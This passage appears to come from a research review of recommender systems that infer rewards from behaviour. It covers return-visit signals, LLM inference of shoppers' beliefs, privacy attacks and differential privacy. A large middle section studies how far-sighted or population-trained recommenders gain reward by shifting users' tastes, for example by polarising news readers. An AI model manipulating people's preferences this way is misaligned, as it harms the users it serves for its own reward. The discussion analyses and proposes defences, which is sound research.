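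Instead of running surveys, some researchers look for behaviour that indicates satisfaction better than clicks do. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), a comment in a *Nature* journal, suggests that observing people for longer could move algorithms from what users want in the moment towards what they think they should do. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method by inferring how useful content was to users from whether they return to the platform.

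They use a *point process*, a model of when events happen, in which each item a user consumes temporarily raises the rate of later visits. The increase fades quickly if the item appealed to impulse and lasts longer if it was really useful. Suppose a gossip clip adds 0.5 visits a day at first and the effect halves every day, while a cookery lesson adds only 0.1 but the effect halves every 30 days. After a week, the clip adds 0.004 visits a day and the lesson 0.085. In total, the clip brings about 0.7 extra visits and the lesson about 4.3. The pattern of return visits can therefore separate usefulness from impulsive attraction, which session length cannot do.

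The two-selves model partly supports this assumption, because in it system 2 alone decides whether to open the app. But even in that model, a visit shows only that the user expects some net benefit, not how much. Users with a net benefit of 10 and users with a net benefit of 1 both come back. Real users also open apps out of habit or in response to a notification. The man who scrolls in bed has returned every night for a year, so a method that equates lasting effects with usefulness would count the videos as useful to him. Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, in which the assumption holds by construction. The next step would be to compare the inferred usefulness with what real users report.

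### Inferring beliefs and reasons

A reward is a single number, and it is the same whether a shopper picked the cheaper kettle because she is short of money or because it matches the kitchen. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to work out the reason instead. Psychologists use *theory of mind* to mean the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to other people. The team, from the bank JPMorganChase, used an LLM to infer the beliefs that might explain users' browsing behaviour.

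The LLM first summarises each action in words and reconstructs from the web page what else the shopper could have chosen. It then proposes several beliefs that would explain the choice, and for each one it must cite the chosen option and a rejected one. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper picked a decorative air freshener over simpler designs, and the LLM inferred that the shopper "values subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony". After removing near-duplicates, the system keeps up to 50 beliefs per person. The LLM turns these into seven personality profiles, all consistent with the behaviour, and the system averages their predictions. Where the evidence is weak, it moves the prediction towards the population average. The whole process cost about $79 per shopper.

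The main strength of the work is that the team could compare its inferences with people's own reports. They used records of Amazon shopping sessions by 46 people who had also answered questions about their shopping habits and personality. On twelve questions about shopping, such as whether they did a lot of research before buying, the predictions were wrong by an average of 0.94 points on a five-point scale. The team converts this to an accuracy of 76.6%, against about 72% for simpler ways of questioning the LLM. They do not report how accurate it would be to predict the average shopper's answers for everyone.

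They do report this for personality, and the result is sobering:

| Prediction of five personality traits | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| LLM with a single profile | 0.945 |
| Published population averages for everyone | 0.836 |
| Seven profiles combined | 0.762 |
| This group's own averages for everyone | 0.662 |

Giving all 46 people the group's average scores worked better than inferring each person's personality from their browsing. The average correlation between inferred and reported traits was 0.10 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.26), so the method may have learned nothing about how individuals differ. With a single profile, the correlation was slightly negative. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stereotyping, such as assuming every careful shopper is an anxious introvert.

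The inferred profiles helped an LLM predict the shoppers' next actions. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted 25.7% of actions exactly with an inferred profile, 19.1% with none, and 17.1% with a profile based on interviews and surveys. The inferred profiles describe specific shopping episodes, which probably makes them more useful for this task. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not mean the LLM gave a better understanding of people than the interviews did.

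Users can read beliefs written in plain language and object to them, which is a clear advantage over rewards. The shoppers in this study had no chance to do so. They had recorded reasons for some of their choices, but the team used these only to write the profiles for comparison and did not check whether the inferred beliefs matched the reasons.

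## Influence and manipulation when preferences are learned from behaviour

Most of the methods described so far assume that a user's tastes stay fixed while the system learns them. But recommendations shape some of those tastes, and someone with no interest in chess may follow it keenly after a month of chess videos. A recommender that learns from behaviour therefore learns partly from behaviour it helped to produce. If it also plans ahead, it may find that it can shift users towards tastes that are easier to serve.

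### Influence, preference shift and manipulation

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as influencing a user if her way of judging outcomes develops differently than it would have without the system. A *preference shift* is a change in what she wants caused by the system's recommendations. Neither is necessarily bad. A maths app that never changed its pupils would be useless, and a news app ought to change what its readers believe.

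*Manipulation* is harder to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and found that they depend on four criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | Difficulty with recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the user raises the reward that the system receives in training | A system may never learn to act on an incentive |
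| Intent | We can understand the system as planning how the influence will affect its objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Few people understand how a feed works, and its designers may not fully understand it either |
| Harm | The user would have been better off without the influence | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

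Intent in this sense distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a system showing one upsetting video while trying out items at random. It does not imply that the system is conscious. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. If a user knows that an app is trying to interest her in opera, the app is persuading her if she is happy with that, and coercing her if she objects but has no real alternative.

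*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on language models, defines AI manipulation slightly differently, as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The difference matters for recommenders because most people know that a video platform is designed to keep them watching, so the objective is hardly hidden, but they may not know that tonight's recommendations will change what they enjoy next month.

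Some researchers avoid the argument about harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition seems too broad, since it would make the maths app manipulative too.

### Why changing a user's taste can pay

The worry about recommenders that learn from behaviour rests on four premises:

1. The recommender maximises the reward it expects over a long period, and it infers that reward from behaviour.
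2. What it shows a user changes her later behaviour.
3. It scores her later behaviour by the preferences she has by then.
4. Some preferences produce more reward than others.

If all four premises hold, a recommender can earn more reward by making a user easier to satisfy than by satisfying the preferences she already has. The third premise can hold without anyone choosing it, because a click on the eighth page reflects the user's preferences at that point, which the earlier pages may have changed. The fourth could hold for ordinary reasons. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong or predictable preferences tend to click more.

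Suppose a woman clicks cooking videos, which she already likes, with probability 0.4. She clicks true-crime videos with probability 0.3, but after five of them she has acquired the taste and the probability rises to 0.6.

| Ten steps of | Clicks per step, 1–5 | Clicks per step, 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| True crime | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| True crime, scored by her original taste | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

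A recommender that looks only at the next click will keep showing her cooking, while one that plans over all ten steps will choose true crime. True crime first pulls ahead at eight steps, with a running total of 3.3 against 3.2 for cooking. With discounting over the ten steps, true crime scores higher if the discount factor is above about 0.87. If we score both plans by her initial taste, cooking gets 4.0 and true crime gets 3.0.

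IRL can supply the first and third premises. With "no click" fixed at zero, the choice model gives true crime a reward of −0.85 before the change and 0.41 after it. The adversarial user model takes the user's past clicks as an input, so its reward network can represent this kind of rise. A recommender that uses such a network to plan can learn to cause the rise. Including past clicks is still sensible, because a reward that ignored them would be wrong for anyone whose taste had changed.

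The example is an instance of a general result. Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a user who has two possible tastes and cannot change back once her taste has changed. They prove that if the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, every optimal policy will change her taste, provided the system plans far enough ahead. The reward lost in making the change affects only how far ahead the system must plan. In their own example, Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist and rates the first push in that direction at −100. Once converted, he rates each further push at +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead gets more total reward by converting him.

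Making the system short-sighted is an obvious remedy, but it encourages clickbait. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets a click now and erodes the user's trust later, while a system with a longer view may avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Platforms have also had to demote angry and sensational posts, which fits the idea that their short-sighted systems had learned to exploit such posts, though we would see much the same thing if the posts were simply popular.

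The argument shows only that the incentive exists. To act on it in the example, a recommender would have to show several true-crime videos that got fewer clicks at first than other videos would have, then detect the extra clicks that came later and attribute them to those earlier videos. This could be difficult with millions of users and noisy data, and many recommenders don't plan ahead at all.

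### Which preferences should count

We could drop the third premise and score the woman's clicks by some other version of her taste. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve, and find a serious flaw in every one. Four of them give these totals in the example, assuming she would have kept her taste for cooking if left alone:

| Taste used for scoring | Cooking | True crime |
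|---|---|---|
| Her taste at each moment | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| The taste she ends with | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| The taste she started with | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| The taste she would have had without the system | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Scoring videos by the user's final taste gives the system an even stronger incentive to change that taste, because the new taste is then applied to the early videos too. The argument for scoring this way is that people often understand an experience better afterwards.

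Scoring by the starting taste protects the woman in this example, but it would trap other people. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his reward, the system would work to keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. Retraining may not free him, because he would express the same preference each time. Scoring by the starting taste can even cause the change it was supposed to prevent. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his present ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

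Comparing a user's taste with what it would have been without the system allows for natural development, but doesn't count it as a benefit when the system helps her taste develop better than it would have alone. The comparison also requires defining "without the system". For a video app, it could mean random videos, the newest videos, a competitor's recommendations or an evening without any app.

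The other four proposals are to forbid all influence, to look only one step ahead, to choose one set of preferences as correct, and to permit a policy only if every version of the user prefers it to the system doing nothing. The last is the most attractive, since it would allow influence that both the old and the new self welcome. But when people change a lot, their old and new selves tend to disagree, and in Bob's case the only policy this rule permits is to do nothing.

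The probabilities alone don't determine whether the recommender's influence was good for the woman. If we replace true crime with classical music and keep every probability the same, many people will think the far-sighted recommender did her a favour. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case. Someone has to supply a normative assumption to judge the influence, just as Armstrong and Mindermann found that one is needed to tell goals from mistakes.

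Asking the user would help. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest questions such as how much time she would like to spend on Facebook next month, and whether she approves of a change after it has happened. I think the first question is more useful for detecting unwanted influence, because successful manipulation could also change her answer to the second.

### Simulated recommenders that change their users

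Training an agent to maximise only its immediate reward does not guarantee that it will ignore later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this with a simple game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. At each step, the agent can invest, which lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. Investing stands for influencing users, which is a loss today but makes tomorrow easier. They trained the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never invest.

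With ordinary training, the agent almost never invested. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of an agent, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Agents in large populations then often invested. Each copy still learned from immediate reward, but the copies that happened to invest did better over time, so more of them survived.

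Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a recommender for a month and keep the one with the most engagement. If one version happens to make its users easier to please, the company may keep it for the engagement this produces, even though no version plans beyond the next click. This seems a more realistic way for recommenders to end up influencing users than by planning far ahead themselves.

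Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Over 20 runs, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than ordinary training, and users' interests drifted sooner and further. It caused more drift only when accuracy exceeded 60%, and less drift below that level. Because the simulation included drift by design, the result shows only that changing the training method can increase it.

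The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own investments. This worked well in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a recommender that does plan ahead. They propose a test for what they call *user tampering*, which compares the policy a recommender learns with the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the recommender is exploiting its influence. The far-sighted recommender in the true-crime example fails this test, because it would have chosen cooking if its recommendations could not change the user's taste.

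Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has three news sources, on the left, centre and right, and gives each user 30 articles. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking one from either of the other sources. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

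Suppose each right-wing article multiplies a user's chance of clicking left-wing ones by 1.25, up to a limit. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Three right-wing articles followed by 27 left-wing ones would get about 20.5 clicks, because the first three raise her chance of clicking left-wing articles to the limit.

The recommender learned a strategy of this kind by Q-learning, a standard RL method. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring which side the user was on, the second quarter mostly showing content from the opposing side, and the second half mostly showing content from the user's own side. It did the same with partisan users who were not part of its training. It showed centrists, whose preferences it could not affect, what they liked.

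A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended ten articles at random and then kept to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because the learning algorithm produced a tampering policy when an acceptable alternative existed. But ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, which may be enough to polarise the user by accident. The crude policy therefore doesn't show what a recommender could earn without polarising anyone.

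The researchers built a polarising effect into the simulation, which had five training users. It shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect, but provides little evidence about how often such effects occur on real platforms.

### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict such effects from ordinary logs before a company launches a recommender.

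Their method trains a neural network on sequences of pages and choices. The network estimates the user's next preferences, and a logit choice model turns these into click probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the logged clicks likely. To test a new recommender, the method estimates a user's current preferences, lets the recommender choose a page and simulates the user's choice. It then adds the page and the choice to the user's history and repeats the process.

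The researchers then judge the predicted changes against two standards that they consider fairly safe: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if the recommender showed items at random. They call the second *natural preference shifts*. A penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for the items she chooses, one based on her current preferences, one on her initial preferences and one on her natural preferences.

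They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt whichever preferences are more convenient, given what they expect to see. The users chose more predictably in some regions of taste than in others, which gave the recommender a reason to move them. These are the average totals when the researchers used the true model of the users:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
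|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted (RL) | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary far-sighted recommender got the most engagement (first column), but from users who would have found its recommendations worthless under their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this. The penalised recommender has the highest sum, which is less surprising because it was trained to maximise that sum.

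Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Few companies would voluntarily accept such a drop. For comparison, *MTRec*'s 7% gain in viewing time was a notable success.

In practice, nobody has the true model of the users, so the researchers repeated the test with the model learned from logs. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the sum for the unpenalised one, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised one, its estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. A likely reason for the overestimate is that the unpenalised recommender drove users towards preferences that were rare in the log. If so, the method is least accurate for recommenders that push users towards unusual preferences, which are the ones that most need checking.

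The researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that RL would manipulate users, and that real preferences may change in more complicated ways. The method also has to assume how preferences produce choices, which raises identification problems.

### Evidence from people

The second premise, that recommendations change later behaviour, is the easiest to test on people. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments on *anchoring*, the tendency of judgements to move towards a number just seen. In two of them, people saw a system's predicted rating for a television programme before giving their own, and their ratings moved towards the prediction. The same research group (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues) later investigated, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), whether displaying ratings differently could reduce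 the bias.

Anchoring may change what people report without changing what they like. Someone who gives four stars after seeing a prediction of four and a half has not necessarily enjoyed the programme more. This is still a problem for anyone who uses ratings to check an inferred reward, because the system's own predictions could make the ratings agree with that reward.

Political opinions are harder to change, at least quickly. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the Liu and colleagues who developed adversarial batch IRL) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that looked like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four real YouTube recommendations. Half the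 participants got two from each political side, and the rest got three from the same side as the video they had just watched.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos chosen by liberals by 6 percentage points and lowered the share chosen by conservatives by 12 points. Opinions barely moved. Most estimated changes were indistinguishable from zero, although the studies could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were both in the third study, where opinions shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

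In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of increasingly extreme videos and found little overall effect on their attitudes. They also found that YouTube's actual recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next. They caution that months of exposure might have effects that an average session of 23 minutes does not.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. The most informative group is the 1,206 users who had previously used the chronological feed, because the experiment moved some of them to the algorithmic one.

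| Effect on | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | No significant effect |

The figures are in standard deviations. A shift of 0.12 would move someone with the median opinion to about the 55th percentile, which is small for one person but could matter in an election.

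The algorithmic feed showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts after they switch the algorithm off, so their chronological feed still shows those accounts' posts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this helps explain why an earlier study on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning the algorithm off. They also caution that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in unmeasured ways.

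The website in the YouTube experiments had no accounts to follow, so it could not have produced this effect. That difference, along with the longer exposure, may explain much of the contrast between the two studies.

An IRL method would treat the new follows as evidence of what these users want. In a sense that would be right, since they chose the accounts and kept them. But nobody could tell from the log alone that the feed had helped create the preference, and a company that inferred a reward from the log would have a reason to show them even more of the same.

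The X experiment supports the second premise well, but it does not show that X's algorithm manipulated anyone by the four criteria. The algorithm promoted engaging posts, and the change in opinion may have been a side effect. To support the whole argument, researchers would have to show that users with changed opinions were more profitable to serve, and that the system had learned to change their opinions for that reason.

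### Users who train their feeds

Users also influence the system, since many know that it tracks their behaviour and act accordingly. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested this with a purpose-built music player, giving participants different information about its algorithm and different incentives concerning what it would play later. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too much of them.

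*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) analyses mathematically how users choose their clicks to influence what a platform learns about them. A naive user clicks everything she likes, whereas a strategic user in the paper's example avoids some comedy videos she enjoys, because they are unlike her other favourites and clicking them would lead the platform to put her in the wrong group. In this example, her strategy benefits both her and the platform.

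IRL can infer the wrong preferences when users choose what to click partly to shape their future recommendations. Suppose watching a cat video is worth 1 more to a woman than skipping it, but she believes that a click will fill her feed with cats and make her later pages worth 2 less. With a discount factor of 0.9, clicking is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 relative to skipping, so under the choice model she clicks 31% of the time. A method that treats each page separately will infer that she dislikes cat videos.

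The sequential methods can correct for this in principle, but only if she correctly predicts how her click will affect the feed. If one click has no effect on the real feed, the log will contain no later loss, and the method will again infer that she dislikes cats.

Strategic behaviour also makes it harder to combine logs from different recommenders. A strategic user may respond differently to the same page under two recommenders because she expects them to infer different things from her response. Her behaviour can therefore change when a company replaces its recommender, even if her tastes do not.

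Researchers disagree about how common strategic behaviour is. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicts that it will be fairly limited, because users have little ability or patience to work out how a recommender responds. It also suggests that much of this behaviour would be cooperative, such as promoting a favourite creator. The survey result suggests that strategic behaviour is more common than this, though people who have just taken part in an experiment about algorithms may overestimate how strategic they have been. Even occasional strategic behaviour matters if it concerns the things people most want to control.

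These refusals to click also contain information that ordinary clicks do not. Someone who skips a video she would enjoy, to keep her feed from filling with similar ones, is showing what she wants from the feed as a whole. That is closer to what she endorses than to what she enjoys in the moment, and a method that recognised such skips could learn valuable information about her preferences.

### European rules on manipulation and recommender design

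Two EU laws bear most directly on these questions. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use, and forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling.

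"Purposefully" is hard to apply to a learning algorithm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) interpret the word through incentive, intent and covertness in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which they wrote before the Act was final. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. The far-sighted recommender in the true-crime example would probably meet this definition, but a short-sighted recommender that a company kept because its users became easier to please probably would not, even though it might affect users just as badly.

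*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a court could get round this by inferring intention from the designer's aims, the product's purpose or the system's foreseeable effects, as it does in negligence cases. This seems more workable than trying to establish what a neural network intended. Some laws against manipulation do not require intent, including British rules on manipulating financial markets, although the American equivalents do (Carroll et al., 2023).

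The requirement of significant harm may be a greater obstacle. A single recommended video does little damage, and a feed's effects are spread over thousands of small choices. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that such harm can add up, for example to years lost in mindless scrolling. Proving it in a particular case would require showing what the person would have done with a different feed, the same comparison that makes influence hard to measure.

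The right to a feed without profiling avoids these problems of proof, because users can exercise it without showing that anyone manipulated them. But the experiment on X suggests that this right has limits. Users who turned the algorithm off after using it for a long time showed no detectable change in their political views and kept following the same accounts.

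## Privacy and what an inferred reward reveals

A platform can store an interaction log, a reward inferred from the log and a policy trained on that reward. These hold different information, and the company can delete one and keep the other two. The platform may therefore retain what it learned about a user after she turns off profiling or deletes her viewing history, even if she expects that information to be erased.

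### A weight that outlives the log

Suppose a man with diabetes buys his groceries online, but has never bought anything with the word "diabetes" on the packet. The shop's reward model has a feature for a group of products that tend to sell to the same customers, including sugar-free sweets, seamless socks and foot cream. The shop showed him one of these products beside an ordinary alternative 50 times, and he bought the one from the group 45 times. Under the choice model with $\eta = 1$, his weight on the feature is $\log(45/5) = 2.20$. A customer who bought from the group 10 times out of 50 would have a weight of −1.39.

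If the man deletes his purchase history, the shop loses the 50 choices but keeps the 2.20 it inferred from them unless someone deletes that too.

The weight contains no dates, prices or product names, so in some ways it reveals less than the log. But it predicts how he will respond to products he has never seen, and the shop can quickly sort a million customers by it. A high weight suggests that a customer has diabetes but doesn't prove it. Suppose 6% of customers have diabetes, and 60% of them have a weight above 2, compared with 2% of everyone else. Then about two-thirds of the customers with a weight above 2 have diabetes, and some of the others may be shopping for a relative.

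The policy can reveal the weight again. Suppose the recommender chooses between two products by a softmax over the user's rewards, and shows the sugar-free sweets 90% of the time and the ordinary ones 10%. Anyone who can query it often enough can compute the difference between the two rewards, $\log(90/10) \approx 2.20$. A recommender that always shows the product with the higher reward reveals only which product that is.

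| | What it holds | What it can disclose | After he deletes the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Products, dates and responses | His habits, and which record is his | Gone |
| Reward | His weight on each feature | Likely traits, and responses to unseen products | Remains if the shop stored it |
| Policy | What to show him | His tastes, to anyone who sees or queries it | Remains until the shop resets or retrains it |

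Some methods do not store a weight for each person. The adversarial user model uses one network for everybody and computes each user's rewards from their past clicks. Without those clicks, it can no longer compute that user's rewards, though the clicks had a small influence on the shared network. A GAIL reward discloses almost nothing about a user once the imitation is perfect, but the policy trained with it would still make recommendations that reflect the user's preferences.

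### Sensitive traits from ordinary choices

Inferring a sensitive trait doesn't require IRL. The best-known evidence is a 2013 study in which Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted the traits of over 58,000 Facebook users from the pages they had liked. According to a talk abstract from the Data Science Lab, the model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, and African Americans from Caucasian Americans in 95%.

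These percentages are AUCs, so 88% means that in 88% of pairs of one gay and one straight man, the model scores the gay man higher. Identifying gay men in a larger group is harder. Suppose 50 men in a thousand are gay and the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches 25 of the gay men will also catch about 46 straight men. The model would be useful to an advertiser, but dangerous if used by a government that persecutes gay people, which would also persecute the straight men the model misidentified.

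Predictions of personality were weaker. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review, reports that the study's predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at between 0.29 and 0.43. Later meta-analyses of social media data found similar values, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in income.

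More recent methods are not necessarily better at inferring private traits. The LLM that inferred shoppers' beliefs from their browsing did much worse on personality than Kosinski and colleagues, who could learn from thousands of users whose traits they already knew. Data like this makes secrets harder to protect. The man with diabetes can keep his diagnosis to himself, but if enough other customers disclose theirs, the shop can learn which purchases go with it and may guess his.

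### Finding one person in an anonymous log

Companies and researchers often replace names with numbers before sharing a log. Netflix did this in 2006, when it published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. It told users that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data.

*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that removing names from film ratings does not make them anonymous. It assumes an attacker who knows a few of the films someone has rated and roughly when they rated them. The attacker's algorithm scores every record by how well it matches, gives more weight to rarely rated films, and accepts the best match only if it scores clearly higher than the second best.

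| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings, 2 of which may be wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 ratings, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 ratings outside the 500 most-rated films, 2 of which may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

The method works because people's records differ so much. Most subscribers had rated some obscure films, and few pairs of people had rated the same ones. Small random changes to the data would not have protected subscribers much, because the algorithm treats them like errors in the attacker's knowledge. Large changes would have ruined the data for the competition.

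These percentages come from a simulation that drew the attacker's information from the records themselves. To test whether real outside information would also work, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the records with public reviews on the film site IMDb. They report identifying known users and uncovering their apparent political views, but they checked only a few dozen IMDb users and call the test a proof of concept. It does not measure what share of subscribers a stranger could identify.

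The research logs that IRL papers use are similar, but an outsider may know less about the people in them. Colleagues discuss films at work, but few could list eight short videos that a coworker skipped last Tuesday. A platform's staff or business partners might have a second log to compare, which would make matching much easier.

### Whether someone's data trained the recommender

*Membership inference* means working out whether a model's training data included a particular person's data. The answer can be sensitive in itself, for example if everyone in the training data was a patient at the same clinic.

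Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, were the first to measure the risk for recommenders. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed IL-Rec.) Their attacker sees a user's past ratings or purchases and the list of items the system recommends, but not the model. If the recommendations closely resemble the user's history, the system has probably learned from it. The attacker builds a substitute recommender and practises on it to learn how close the resemblance must be.

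They tested the attack on music data from Amazon and Last.fm and film data from MovieLens. The best AUC was 0.987, for a neural recommender on the Amazon data. On Last.fm, the AUC fell from 0.929 to 0.827 when the attacker's substitute used the wrong algorithm. On MovieLens, a different mismatch raised it from 0.871 to 0.931, so keeping the algorithm secret gives little protection.

The test was fairly easy, however, because the attacker only had to distinguish members' personal recommendations from the lists of most popular items given to non-members. Many real systems personalise recommendations for new users after a few clicks, before retraining on their data, so new users' lists would look much more like members' lists. Zhang and colleagues' proposed defence also depends on this set-up. It gives non-members a random selection from a larger pool of popular items, which reduced the attack's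 performance by more than 12%, 33% or 41%, depending on the recommender.

*Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) found that attacks that rely on a substitute recommender weaken considerably when the attacker knows neither the real recommender's design nor what its data look like. It proposes a simpler test that needs no substitute and checks whether the recommendations are closer to the user's history or to popular items. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, still considers recommenders vulnerable, but notes that attackers have to rely on indirect signals and that errors in estimating items' features can mislead them.

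An attacker who already has someone's full history usually has little left to learn. The technique may be more useful to users. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can use it to audit a recommender. The man with diabetes, for example, could look for signs that the shop was still using what he had deleted.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect what a system releases. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two adjacent inputs $d$ and $d'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

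$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

For a recommender, two inputs might count as adjacent if they differ only in one person's log. The number $\epsilon$ is the *privacy budget*, with a smaller budget giving stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the training data included the man's log. With $\delta = 0$, seeing the output can raise that to at most 52.5% if $\epsilon = 0.1$, 73% if $\epsilon = 1$, and 99.995% if $\epsilon = 10$.

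Designers meet the definition by adding noise, and what they protect depends on where they add it.

| Noise in | Protects | Leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The data, before the company receives them | Each person's log, even from the company | Patterns across the population |
| The training | One person's influence on a shared model | The original log, and rewards computed from it |
| The policy's choices | What each recommendation gives away | The log and the reward inside the company |

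Noise can also be added to the data. Suppose each customer's phone reports whether the customer bought foot cream, but gives the wrong answer 27% of the time. This satisfies the definition with $\epsilon = 1$. If 10% of 10,000 customers bought it, about 31.5% of the reports will be "yes". The shop knows the error rate and can work back to 10%, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points instead of the 0.6 it would have with accurate reports. But a single "yes" raises the probability that the customer bought foot cream only from 10% to 23%, so it is a poor basis for recommending anything to that customer.

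The usual choice for a large shared network is to add noise during training. This makes membership inference harder, but the shop can still learn that buying seamless socks is associated with diabetes, because that pattern doesn't depend on any one customer. The shop can then apply the pattern to anyone whose purchases it has.

Noise in the policy's choices protects privacy less as the number of recommendations grows. If each recommendation has a privacy budget of 0.1, a hundred of them may use up a budget of 10.

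A reward for one person is especially hard to protect this way. Suppose the man's log produces a weight above 2 with probability 0.9. If $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, any other log, even that of someone who has never bought foot cream, must produce such a weight with probability at least 0.33. Adding enough noise to achieve this would make the weight of little use for recommendations, but the weight would reveal his tastes if much less were added.

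### Recovering a reward from a private policy

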